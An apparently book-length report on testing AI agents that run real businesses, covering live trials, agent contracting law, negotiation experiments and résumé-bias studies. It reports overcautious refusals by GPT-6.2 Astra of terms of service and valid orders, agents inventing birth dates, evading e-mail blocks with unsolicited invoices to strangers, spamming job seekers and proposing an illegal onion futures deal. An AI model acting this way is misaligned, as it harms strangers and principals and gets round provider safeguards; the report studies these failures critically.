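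For many messages that loss matters, because an agent that never receives an angry reply from a wholesaler can't show whether it learns from one. Andon Labs could leave routine orders unreviewed, since suppliers are paid for them, but review applications to authorities and any second attempt to change an order. It could also tell suppliers at the start that an agent places the orders, give them a person to call and offer to pay for time spent on the agent's mistakes. Suppliers could then refuse to take part, though some who agreed might treat the agent differently from an ordinary customer, which would make the test less realistic.

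## Parallel trials with real money

Neither the store nor the café can show which model is the better manager, because the models ran them at different times. Testers can avoid this problem by running several agents at the same time. The trials that have done this used real bank accounts and real customers but lasted only a few days.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

On December 5, 2026, Andon Labs published the results of Make Me a Million-Bench, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and ran five businesses. Every business started with $1,000 on November 30 and had 77 hours to make a profit.

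According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business received a US bank account with a debit card, an account with the payment company Stripe, web hosting, a browser, e-mail and the ability to start helper agents. Andon Labs banned cold outreach (contacting strangers uninvited to sell them something). The businesses had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours, and could not sell anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot.

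All fifteen businesses lost money.

| Model | Business | Sales | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Exhibit Volume | 0 | $18 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Shack Atlas | 0 | $30 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nolan Drawing Office | 0 | $64 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jolly Take | 0 | $81 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Gathered Portrait | 0 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Tacky & Bright | 0 | $95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | $104 |
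| Claude Fable 5.2 | Rescheck Desk | 4 | $134 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Santa Picked Up | 4 | $177 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Pine & Crew | 0 | $130 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | ClearLoad | 1 | $265 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Hearthwish | 0 | $273 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Giltpost | 0 | $303 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | DayRun Print | 0 | $311 |

The average loss per business was $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Fable 5.2 and $256 for Gemini 4 Neon. Astra therefore ranked first without selling anything, while Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and came second. Each model had only five businesses, and results varied widely among them, so a second trial could easily produce a different ranking.

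All 12 sales came through Google Ads, so an agent's result depended heavily on what it paid for visitors and how many of them bought something. According to Faisal, 1.7% of clicks on Fable 5.2's ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Its 11 sales must therefore have taken about 650 clicks. Fable 5.2 took in $698 and lost $1,013, so it spent about $1,711, or $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63.

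Even if better websites had raised the share of clicks that led to a purchase to 4%, Fable 5.2 would have made 26 sales worth about $1,650, slightly less than it spent. It also needed cheaper clicks or more expensive products. Rescheck Desk sold energy-code permit reports to builders for an average of $79, and Same Day Funeral Programs earned an average of $169 per order. The other five sales brought in only about $44 in total. At a purchase rate of 1.7%, a business pays for about 59 clicks per sale, so advertising a $9 product can hardly be profitable.

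The funeral business had the highest revenue of all fifteen ($338) and the largest loss, because it spent about $841. Rescheck Desk did better, earning back about 70% of its costs. Andon Labs concludes that the leading models cannot yet run a profitable business by themselves but are getting close, and Rescheck Desk's result somewhat supports this. However, the published losses leave out the cost of running the models, which could be larger than all the other costs combined.

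### Why the most cautious agent won

GPT-6.2 Astra calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. This was correct under this scoring, since an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all fifteen businesses. But 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' view that Astra's conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. Astra spent an average of only $65 per business on advertising, so it could gather little evidence of whether anyone would buy.

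The short trial favoured cautious agents. A new business has to pay for its website and first ads right away, while repeat customers and good reviews come later, if at all. Early advertising also shows the owner which ads attract buyers. An agent that spent $450 in three days to learn this might have made a profit in the second week, but the trial ended before then.

The small number of businesses also favoured caution. Suppose that one new business in twenty earns $10,000 and the others lose $200 each. These figures are invented, but many start-ups have this pattern of frequent small losses and rare large gains. The average business then makes $310, so an owner with enough money should want the agent to keep starting them. But if an agent starts only five, there is a 77% chance that all of them fail, and it then ranks below an agent that did nothing.

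Forcing the agents to spend a minimum amount would not help, because an agent that expected to fail would waste the money. Andon Labs could instead let the businesses run for several months, or estimate what a buyer would pay for each one at the end. Asking each agent for a sales forecast before it spent anything would also help. Andon Labs could then check whether Astra's pessimism was justified, and an agent that correctly advised against a bad idea would deserve credit.

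The earlier version of Astra, GPT-6 Astra, made about $15,000 in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, where customers come as soon as the agent stocks the machine. In the live trial, agents had to choose a product and find customers for it, and most failed before they could make the mistakes with stock, prices or suppliers that the simulation measures.

### Birth dates, terms of service and a Santa actor

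Agents in the trial also had problems that simulated agents never encounter, because websites expect their users to be people. Some sign-up forms ask for a date of birth, which an agent does not have. Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up, while Fable 5.2 refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity".

Websites use birth dates to check a user's age or identity, so a false one can defeat a safeguard. It can also put the principal's account at risk if the website later asks for proof. The principal could prevent this by naming a person who is responsible for the business and whose details the agent may use.

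GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses. This made it much harder for the agent to do anything, since nearly every online service requires users to accept terms. Some caution is reasonable because the terms may bind the principal. But Andon Labs had told the agent to run a business, and a human manager would accept dozens of such terms without asking. An owner could resolve this by listing in the instructions the services whose terms the agent may accept.

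Astra also interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers who wanted to pay. One was a Santa actor who was available within the 24 hours, so the order would not have broken the rule. These refusals do not appear as losses in the accounts, so, as with the missing sandwiches at Andon Café, someone has to read the agent's messages to notice the money it could have earned.

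Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent of the three and completed tasks that the others passed to a person. It was also the one that invented birth dates and promised customers things it did not yet have. An agent can avoid asking for help by making something up, so a tester should check how Neon completed those tasks. Counting only the requests for help would make Neon look like the best agent and Astra, which asked 21 times, look like a poor one. If people did carry out some of the tasks that the other agents handed over, the businesses were less autonomous than Andon Labs' ban on human help suggests.

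The three agents' conduct gives a little evidence on whether simulations predict how a model will treat real people. GPT-6 Astra never lied in Vending-Bench 2, and its successor was just as careful here. Fable 5 lied to simulated suppliers, but Fable 5.2 refused to give a real website a false birth date. The difference could come from the newer model, the real setting or the kind of lie, since the model may treat a false birth date differently from a false claim in a negotiation.

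### Invoices to strangers

Bottleneck Labs imposed fewer rules. Its first trial, described in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, had just one agent, Saul, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Saul took over GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users, and had $350, its own computer and 24 hours to "grow this business as much as possible, now".

Saul began sensibly by checking the app's finances and users and making some legitimate improvements to its code. It then spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. It could not post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a website for new products, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. Its browser also used up the computer's memory, which stopped all work for three of the trial's 24 hours.

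As the deadline approached, the agent paid $99.50 to a service that recruits people to test apps. It ordered 50 testers and set up the campaign to give them an incentive to pay for GutCheck. It also sent many e-mails to people who had tried early versions of the app. In the last 12 hours, it changed the price six times, starting with an offer of $4.99 a year and ending by making the app free. By the end, GutCheck had 66 users and no new revenue.

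The money in the agent's accounts fell by $99.50, exactly what the campaign cost, although the paid testers would have counted as a success if growth had been the only measure. The title of the online version gives a loss of $447, which presumably includes about $347 for running the model.

Not everyone the agent contacted minded. It asked Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, for permission to advertise on the group's forum, as a considerate human marketer would have done, and he allowed it. When a security check blocked the agent, it asked Roberts to post the message himself. He agreed, though this meant doing unpaid work for somebody else's experiment.

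In the second trial, published in September 2026, Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 each and 72 hours, this time with the sole instruction to make money. All the agents had unlocked computers, bank accounts, Stripe accounts and new e-mail addresses. Together they sent 2,797 e-mails, bought ads that appeared 76 times, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned $5, which one agent had paid itself.

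The agent that sent most of the false invoices ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and sold audits of public software projects. It first sent the projects' owners free reports, until its e-mail provider stopped it. It subscribed to a second provider and sent another 113 e-mails before that provider temporarily blocked its account. The agent then used Stripe invoices to reach people by e-mail, because Stripe e-mails anyone who receives an invoice. It sent 50 invoices to strangers, for between $49 and $599 each and $12,350 in total.

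The invoices began as a way around the limit on e-mails. In its reasoning, the agent called Stripe a "legitimate workaround for delivery". It considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, then decided it was acceptable because the recipients had already received a free report. This suggests the agent was not simply trying to defraud people, but that makes no difference to someone who pays the invoice by mistake. The agent running on xAI's Grok 4.5 also hit its e-mail limit, found the same method and sent invoices for another $81.

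Grok 4.5's agent had been offering to rewrite résumés. It collected hundreds of e-mail addresses from a job seekers' discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Some recipients replied "STOP" or "stop spamming me", and one wrote publicly that the messages were coming about three times a day.

Bottleneck Labs halted the Qwen agent when people began complaining about the spam. The recipients had done the monitoring that the operators should have done, and they complained only after the harm had occurred. The company also stopped Grok's agent, so not all seven agents ran for the full 72 hours. This makes little difference to a comparison of revenue, since no agent earned anything, but it makes a comparison of conduct less reliable because the two worst agents had less time to misbehave.

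Qwen's agent would have finished with the highest revenue if a stranger had paid a $49 invoice before the company voided it. When every agent earns close to nothing, one dishonest act like this can decide a ranking based on money, so testers should remove income from such acts before comparing the agents.

Almost all of the other agents were inactive for most of the trial, and the one running on Muse paused for more than 40 hours in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had bought fake customers in the first trial, offered to repair companies' web pages and sent 20 messages that nobody answered. There was only one run of each kind, so its milder conduct could be due to the different instructions, the longer deadline or chance.

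Running the seven models cost about $2,800, or $400 each, while the agents spent about $51 each on their businesses. Make Me a Million-Bench used different models, which may have cost much more or less to run. If they also cost about $400 each, that would be more than twice the average published loss of $183 per business.

### With and without cold outreach

The ban on cold outreach largely explains why the two companies' trials produced such different mistakes. An agent without customers can either send messages for free or buy advertising. Bottleneck Labs' agents mostly sent messages, so much of the harm from their failures fell on strangers and is hard to see in the accounts. Andon Labs' agents had to buy ads, so their failures cost the principal money and showed up as a loss.

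The three models in Make Me a Million-Bench sent no spam, but this is therefore only weak evidence that they would send none without a ban. They may have been obeying the rule, which is useful to know but is a different finding. The trials also used different models, so it is unclear how much of the difference in spam comes from the rule.

Other rules also keep some errors from showing up and may create others. An agent that has to offer easy refunds has less opportunity to withhold them, as several models did in Vending-Bench 2. The delivery rule prevents an agent from taking money for something it will never supply, but it also led Astra to reject good orders. A report on a live trial should therefore list its rules next to its results.

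A tester could measure the effect of a ban without bothering strangers. The same models would run the same businesses twice, once with the ban in their instructions and once without it, while the scaffold held back every message to a new address. The tester could then count the messages each agent tried to send and read them. The agent would have to believe that its messages had gone out, because it would change its plans once it noticed they hadn't.

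### The same goods in four markets

In both companies' multi-model trials, the agents chose their own businesses, so a worse manager could outperform a better one by having a better idea. Giving them all the same business would solve that problem, but they would then compete for the same customers and bid against each other for the same ads. An experiment by Anthropic avoided both problems by repeating a whole market.

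Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers on Slack, haggled and closed deals without consulting the people they represented.

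Anthropic ran this market four times at once, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees did not know which market's deals would be carried out. After they completed a survey, Anthropic revealed that it was one of the two with only Opus agents, and they met to exchange the goods.

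In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The table compares Opus with Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect, so a small value makes luck a less likely explanation.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
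| Price of an item sold by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price when Opus is the seller, all markets | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when Opus is the buyer, all markets | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

These differences are large for this market. Half the items sold for $12 or less, and the average price was about $20. Across the four markets, each person took part in fewer than six deals on average, so two extra deals are a considerable advantage. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

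Anthropic assigned the models at random, so nicer belongings or more patience cannot explain why Opus users got better results. Anthropic also compared results for the same person across the two mixed markets, and for the same item.

The price estimates are a little less certain than the number of deals. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents decided which deals to make. The company acknowledges that if Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of its price advantage would come from choosing them and not from haggling. A simple comparison of averages would exaggerate the effect even more. Opus agents sold at an average price of $24.18 to Haiku agents and $18.63 to other Opus agents. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that the table gives for the buyer's model, probably in part because the two groups of deals involved different goods.

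The estimates also describe an advantage over other people in the market, which would mostly disappear if everyone had the better model. An Opus seller raises the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowers it by $2.45, so the effects nearly cancel out when both sides use Opus. Some of the extra deals may have been ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made. A better agent could therefore improve a business's results only until its suppliers and competitors buy the same one.

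Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on models because participants chose their own style, and people who want an aggressive agent may differ from the others in what they own or how much they care about the price. Anthropic notes that its finding is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which how people instructed their agents did affect performance.

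### Did the people with the weaker agent notice?

The employees rated each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic also asked the participants to rank their results from all four markets. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

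The ranking is only modest evidence for this. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate preference. The nearly identical fairness ratings are more convincing, and they make sense because a person who pays $14 for a lamp can't know that another agent would have paid $11.50.

Ordinary customers and shop owners would have even less chance to notice, because they would see only one agent's results. If an agent paid $2.45 too much for every $20 of stock, the shop's purchasing costs would be about 12% too high, and the owner might blame the wholesalers or inflation. Running several agents on the same goods can reveal this error, which can't be detected from a single business's accounts.

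Three of the four markets were hypothetical, including both with Haiku agents. This probably had little effect on the haggling, since the agents had the same task in all four. But nobody had to hand over an item at a price a Haiku agent had accepted, so the experiment cannot show how often people would refuse to honour a bad deal.

The market that counted did reveal mistakes that depended on the people the agents represented. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. An automatic test would probably have scored this as a success, because the agent had correctly guessed what he liked. Another agent, while arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, said that it had just moved into a new home.

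The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered to trade with colleagues, and both sides of every deal used Claude. A professional wholesaler using another company's agent might bargain much harder, or try to trick a Claude agent into revealing the highest price it would pay. Anthropic points out that it had not made the market especially competitive. The experiment is good evidence that one model can outbargain another without the loser noticing, but it doesn't show how much a shop would lose this way.

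### Trading contests

Some testers compare agents in financial markets instead. In Alpha Arena, which the research company Nof1 first held in autumn 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max came first, gaining roughly 22%, and a DeepSeek model made a small profit. The other four lost money, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than half of its funds. Here too, an agent that did nothing would have ranked well, in third place.

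All six models faced the same prices at the same time, which makes the comparison fairer than one between different businesses, such as a funeral printer and a Santa business. But the results still depend partly on luck, because a model that tends to bet on falling prices will do well in any two weeks when prices fall, whether or not it has skill. To separate skill from luck, a tester has to see how the models trade in many different periods.

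Recorded prices make this possible without risking any money. Suppose an agent buys a tenth of a bitcoin when the price is $110,000 and sells it at $108,000. It loses $200, plus fees. From the same prices, the tester can work out that betting the same amount on a fall would have gained $200, less fees, and that staying out would have lost nothing. A trade of $11,000 is far too small to noticeably change the price of bitcoin, so the tester can assume that the market would have moved in the same way whatever the agent did.

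A shop's records do not allow this calculation. If a shop sells four candles at $30 each, its accounts cannot show how many it would have sold at $20, because they do not record the customers who found $30 too expensive. The tester has to try the lower price or assume a formula for demand, as Vending-Bench does. A shop's earlier behaviour also affects its later sales because customers remember a refused refund, whereas the way an agent treats people does not affect the price of bitcoin.

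Replayed prices don't respond to an agent's trades, whereas in a real market a large order moves the price, and thousands of copies of one model selling at once might too. A model may also have learned from its training data what happened to bitcoin in a given month. Testers can avoid this by using only prices from after the model's training, or by holding a live contest.

Trading contests also provide little evidence of how an agent treats people. An exchange matches orders automatically, so an agent cannot talk it into a discount or bill it for work the agent has not done. A contest can show that an agent takes too much risk or wastes money on fees, but an agent that trades well and carefully might still spam job seekers if it were promoting a shop.

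Some of a shop's purchases resemble trading, in that a tester can save every seller's prices and later calculate what another agent would have paid. This works when an agent buys napkins from a web shop with fixed prices, but not when it negotiates with a wholesaler by e-mail, because the price then depends partly on what the agent writes.

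## Contracts and what makes a commitment binding

A tester who has saved every seller's prices can judge a napkin purchase the same day. A three-year electricity contract takes longer to judge because signing it doesn't change the bank balance. The bills arrive monthly, and their total depends on how long the business needs electricity and on what the contract and the law allow if the principal wants to leave early.

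An ordinary order is legally a contract too, since one side promises to deliver and the other to pay, but both usually do so within days. Agreements that run for months or years are harder to test.

### Can software agree to a contract?

In the United States, software could form contracts long before language models existed. Section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states, covers "electronic agents", which can be as simple as the checkout of a web shop. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed it. A program can also form a contract with a person, for example one who clicks a button knowing that this will complete a purchase. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Act.

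The only objection Section 14 rules out is that nobody read the agreement. Under Minnesota's version, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Automated Transactions*, the law that otherwise applies to a contract still determines its terms. A deal that would be illegal between two people is still illegal when two programs make it.

Some lawyers doubt that this reasoning extends to agents that use judgment. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to create a contractual promise. Mona's brief, to run Andon Café profitably and work out the details, was very vague. If Scholz is right, Mona's promises to suppliers might not have bound Andon Labs. This would protect owners from their agents' mistakes but give suppliers a good reason to refuse orders from agents.

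The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) came closer to the opposite view in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The Model Law is a template with no force until a country enacts it. It explicitly covers systems that behave unpredictably. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, article 7 attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it to carry them out, even if the outcome was unexpected. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists factors for identifying that person, such as who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits. For the café, all of these point to Andon Labs and not to the company that supplies the model. Under article 10, a firm cannot excuse a breach of the law merely because it used an automated system.

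Under Article 8, which countries can leave out, the other party cannot rely on what an agent did if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the principal did not expect it. This would probably release an owner from a deal like the one an office agent made when it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It would not help with the 120 eggs that Mona bought, because a wholesaler has no reason to know that a café lacks a stove. Most bad orders are like the eggs, so the principal would still have to pay for them.

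An owner may also find article 8 harder to use as more becomes known about how agents fail. UNCITRAL notes that information about how a system operates can affect what its user should have expected. After several reports of agents giving goods away, an owner would struggle to argue that another giveaway was unexpected.

Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance how to treat an agent's errors. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this purpose at the European Law Institute (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026). The institute adopted model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025.

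### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

A firm can owe money because of what its software told a customer, even if they had no contract on those terms. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, applied for the reduction and was refused.

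In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, so the airline owed the C$650.88 difference plus interest and fees, a total of C$812.02.

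Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means that it had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them and lost money. The case therefore does not show that a chatbot can make a binding contract, although it is sometimes taken to. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia also cannot bind courts elsewhere, but the reasoning would apply easily to a shop agent that invents a returns policy.

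Because reliance must be reasonable, the legal effect of a false statement depends on who receives it. Somebody who had made up the 99% discount at Andon Café could not reasonably have relied on Mona's congratulations, but an honest customer who was promised a smaller discount by the agent might have a claim. Testers reading the transcripts should therefore pay most attention to false promises that an ordinary customer would believe.

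These promises are easy to miss in a short test. Moffatt bought the first ticket, for C$794.98, on the day of the chat, and Air Canada had to pay him 15 months later. If a test had ended after 77 hours, the chatbot's answer would have seemed only to have helped sell a ticket.

### Bargaining between agents

Researchers have tested how well agents negotiate terms by having them bargain with each other thousands of times. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models buy and sell real products, from electronics to cars and houses, in simulated negotiations of up to 30 rounds. Both agents had the list price, but only the seller had the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, the highest of which was 20% above the list price. The lowest was 20% below the wholesale cost, so the agents should have ended those negotiations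 without a deal.

Some agents agreed to deals that broke their limits. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. OpenAI's o3, the best bargainer overall, did so in 2.7% and 0.5% of cases, respectively. GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget least often, in 0.4% of cases, so skill at bargaining does not guarantee that an agent will stay within its limits.

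A payment tool that enforces the budget would prevent only some of these errors. Several models with a generous budget paid more than the list price, often because the seller asked for the buyer's budget, the buyer revealed it despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary, and the seller then raised its price towards that figure. Buyers with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. Their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller than that of buyers with the tightest budgets, partly because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can only buy at a discount.

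Zhu and colleagues also measured the cost of having the weaker agent. They compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong bargainer, with deals between DeepSeek-R1 and one of three weaker models. The weaker models paid 1% to 2% more as buyers and received 7% to 14% less as sellers. These are percentages of the price, so a shop with thin margins would lose a much larger share of its profit. But the average price in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so houses largely determined the result.

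Newer models make fewer deals that lose money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew the likely demand for a product, the seller did not, and they had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the companies' best models.

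The stronger model did not always get the better deal. It did among OpenAI's models, where a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the joint gain against a GPT-5.2 seller, and the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2% against the same seller. Alibaba's best model, however, kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models, although it was highly capable. The stronger model had the advantage in Anthropic's Project Deal, but every agent there was a Claude model, so that result may not hold between different companies' models.

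The principal's instructions mattered even more. Liang and Xu told the agents how much each side would lose from delay, and these settings accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how the agents divided the gain. An owner comparing two agents should therefore give both the same instructions about urgency. Otherwise, the one told to be more patient may look like the better negotiator.

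Delay was also the main inefficiency. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. Under the assumed penalties for waiting, the extra rounds destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible gain. Real agents can exchange three offers within minutes, so they might lose almost nothing, but they would lose more if each reply took a day, as in Vending-Bench.

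In these experiments, the agents knew the formula for their profit, so they could check whether a deal would lose money. No such formula exists for an electricity contract, because nobody knows what electricity will cost in two years. Both experiments end when the agents agree, so they leave out cancellation and anything else that can go wrong during a contract. They also don't test whether an agent notices that a deal is illegal.

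### Onions, a security guard and electricity

The agents in the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's office shop, had trouble with the law. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large amount of onions in January. The chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, was enthusiastic and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop.

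These terms were risky for the shop. If onions cost $0.80 a pound, it would owe the engineer $60, and at $1.30 it would owe $260. The most it could gain was $260, if onions became free, but its possible loss had no limit. Seymour Cash asked for no fee for taking this risk. It cancelled the plan only after another employee pointed out that, as Anthropic explains, the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts.

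Human approval of the shop's purchases would probably have come too late, since no payment was due until January. A tester would have to check the agents' promises as well as their purchases.

After an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent offered that employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed this out and added that the agent had no authority to hire anyone. The agent replied that the chief executive would have to approve the job anyway. If the employee had accepted and worked a shift, a rule like article 10 of the Model Law would have stopped the shop from defending the low wage by saying that software had set it.

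Mona's electricity contract for the café was more ordinary and went ahead. According to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*, it runs for three years. The fixed price protects the café if electricity becomes more expensive, but the contract may last longer than the café stays open. In May, The Durango Herald reported that less than $5,000 of the café's original budget remained and that it was unclear how long the experiment would last. An experienced manager might have paid a little more per month for the right to leave early.

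Mona also took payment for things the café would have to provide later. According to PYMNTS, one customer paid $952 for 300 codes that other people could exchange for a free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. Both may have been good deals, but the café received the $952 at once and still had to make up to 300 coffees. Andon Labs similarly described the cheap store credit that one of its office agents sold as effectively a loan on terrible terms. A score based on the bank balance includes the money from such a sale but not what the business owes in return.

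The largest commitments were the two leases, which people at Andon Labs signed. Mona read the café's lease and drew up a list of tasks, including the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. This is evidence that Mona can work with a lease, but not that it can choose a good one.

### Recording a contract as exposure

Testers can make a contract's future costs visible by recording them as an exposure on the day the agent signs. The exposure is the monthly payment times the number of remaining months, minus what the principal would save by cancelling now.

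Suppose a café agrees to pay a fixed $300 a month for electricity for 36 months, or $10,800 in total. These figures are invented. The table shows how much the café could owe under different cancellation terms.

| Cancellation terms | Saved by cancelling at once | Exposure at signing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No early exit | $0 | $10,800 |
| Fee of half the remaining payments | $5,400 | $5,400 |
| Three months' notice | $9,900 | $900 |

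All three contracts look the same in the first month's accounts, but the first commits the café to 12 times as much as the third. A café with less than $5,000 in the bank could afford to cancel the third contract but not the first. Many real electricity contracts fix the unit price rather than the monthly bill, so a café that closed would owe much less under them.

A large exposure isn't necessarily a mistake, because the café needs electricity and would have to pay someone for it. An agent that signed nothing would have no exposure, but the café would have no electricity. GPT-6.2 Astra would do well on this measure because it refused to accept websites' terms of service, which is also why it got little done. The tester therefore also needs to record the other offers available on the day of signing.

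If another supplier had offered the same terms for $270 a month, the agent's choice would waste $30 a month, or $1,080 over three years. Only $30 of this, less than 3%, would appear in the first month's accounts. A 77-hour trial, like Make Me a Million-Bench, would capture about $3, and probably nothing if the supplier bills at the end of the month.

Comparing a fixed price with a variable one is harder. If electricity later becomes cheaper, the fixed price will look like a mistake even if it was a sensible precaution. A tester should judge the choice by what the agent could have known when it signed, including how likely the café was to close early.

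The same record can include promises that have no monthly payment. If a coffee costs the café $1 to make, the 300 codes could cost it up to $300, and that amount falls as people use them. A single figure would be misleading for the onion contract, so the tester could list what the shop would owe at several January prices. For an illegal contract, the tester also needs a lawyer's estimate of the possible penalty, which could be larger than all the payments in the contract.

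## Hiring and managing people

A tester can use the wage and notice period to record a job offer as exposure, as with an electricity contract. But that figure doesn't show whether the agent chose a suitable person or rejected others for bad reasons. Researchers have studied these choices by giving language models pairs of nearly identical résumés and, in one large experiment, by having an AI interview real applicants. Luna and Mona, the agents at Andon Labs' store and café, have hired staff themselves.

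### Résumés that differ in one detail

In a résumé test, researchers change one detail of a résumé, such as the applicant's name, and have a model judge both versions. The qualifications are the same, so any consistent difference in the results must come from the changed detail. Economists have long sent such pairs to human employers, but a language model can judge far more of them.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 361,000 invented résumés. The models scored women somewhat higher than men with the same qualifications, and scored Black men lower. If an employer had hired everyone above a certain score, these differences would have changed an applicant's chance of getting the job by about one to three percentage points.

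Wilson and Caliskan (2024) report more alarming figures in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. The models they tested favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests, and women's names in only 11.1%. These percentages show how often the models had a statistically significant preference. They don't measure how strong it was, and with enough résumés even a slight preference becomes significant.

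The two studies also found different results for women, perhaps because they tested different kinds of software. Wilson and Caliskan used models that turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and rank applicants by how similar the lists are, whereas An and colleagues asked chatbots to score applicants. An employer can't assume that a result for one screening tool holds for another.

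The impact ratio, a common measure of such gaps, is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose 200 women and 100 men apply for a job, and the agent interviews 60 of the women and 24 of the men. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio for men is 24/30, or 0.8. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

The ratio between two groups' selection rates depends heavily on how selective the employer is. If an agent interviews 50% of one group and 47% of another, the ratio is 0.94. If it interviews 10% and 7%, the gap is still three percentage points, but the ratio is 0.70. A tester should therefore report both rates along with the ratio.

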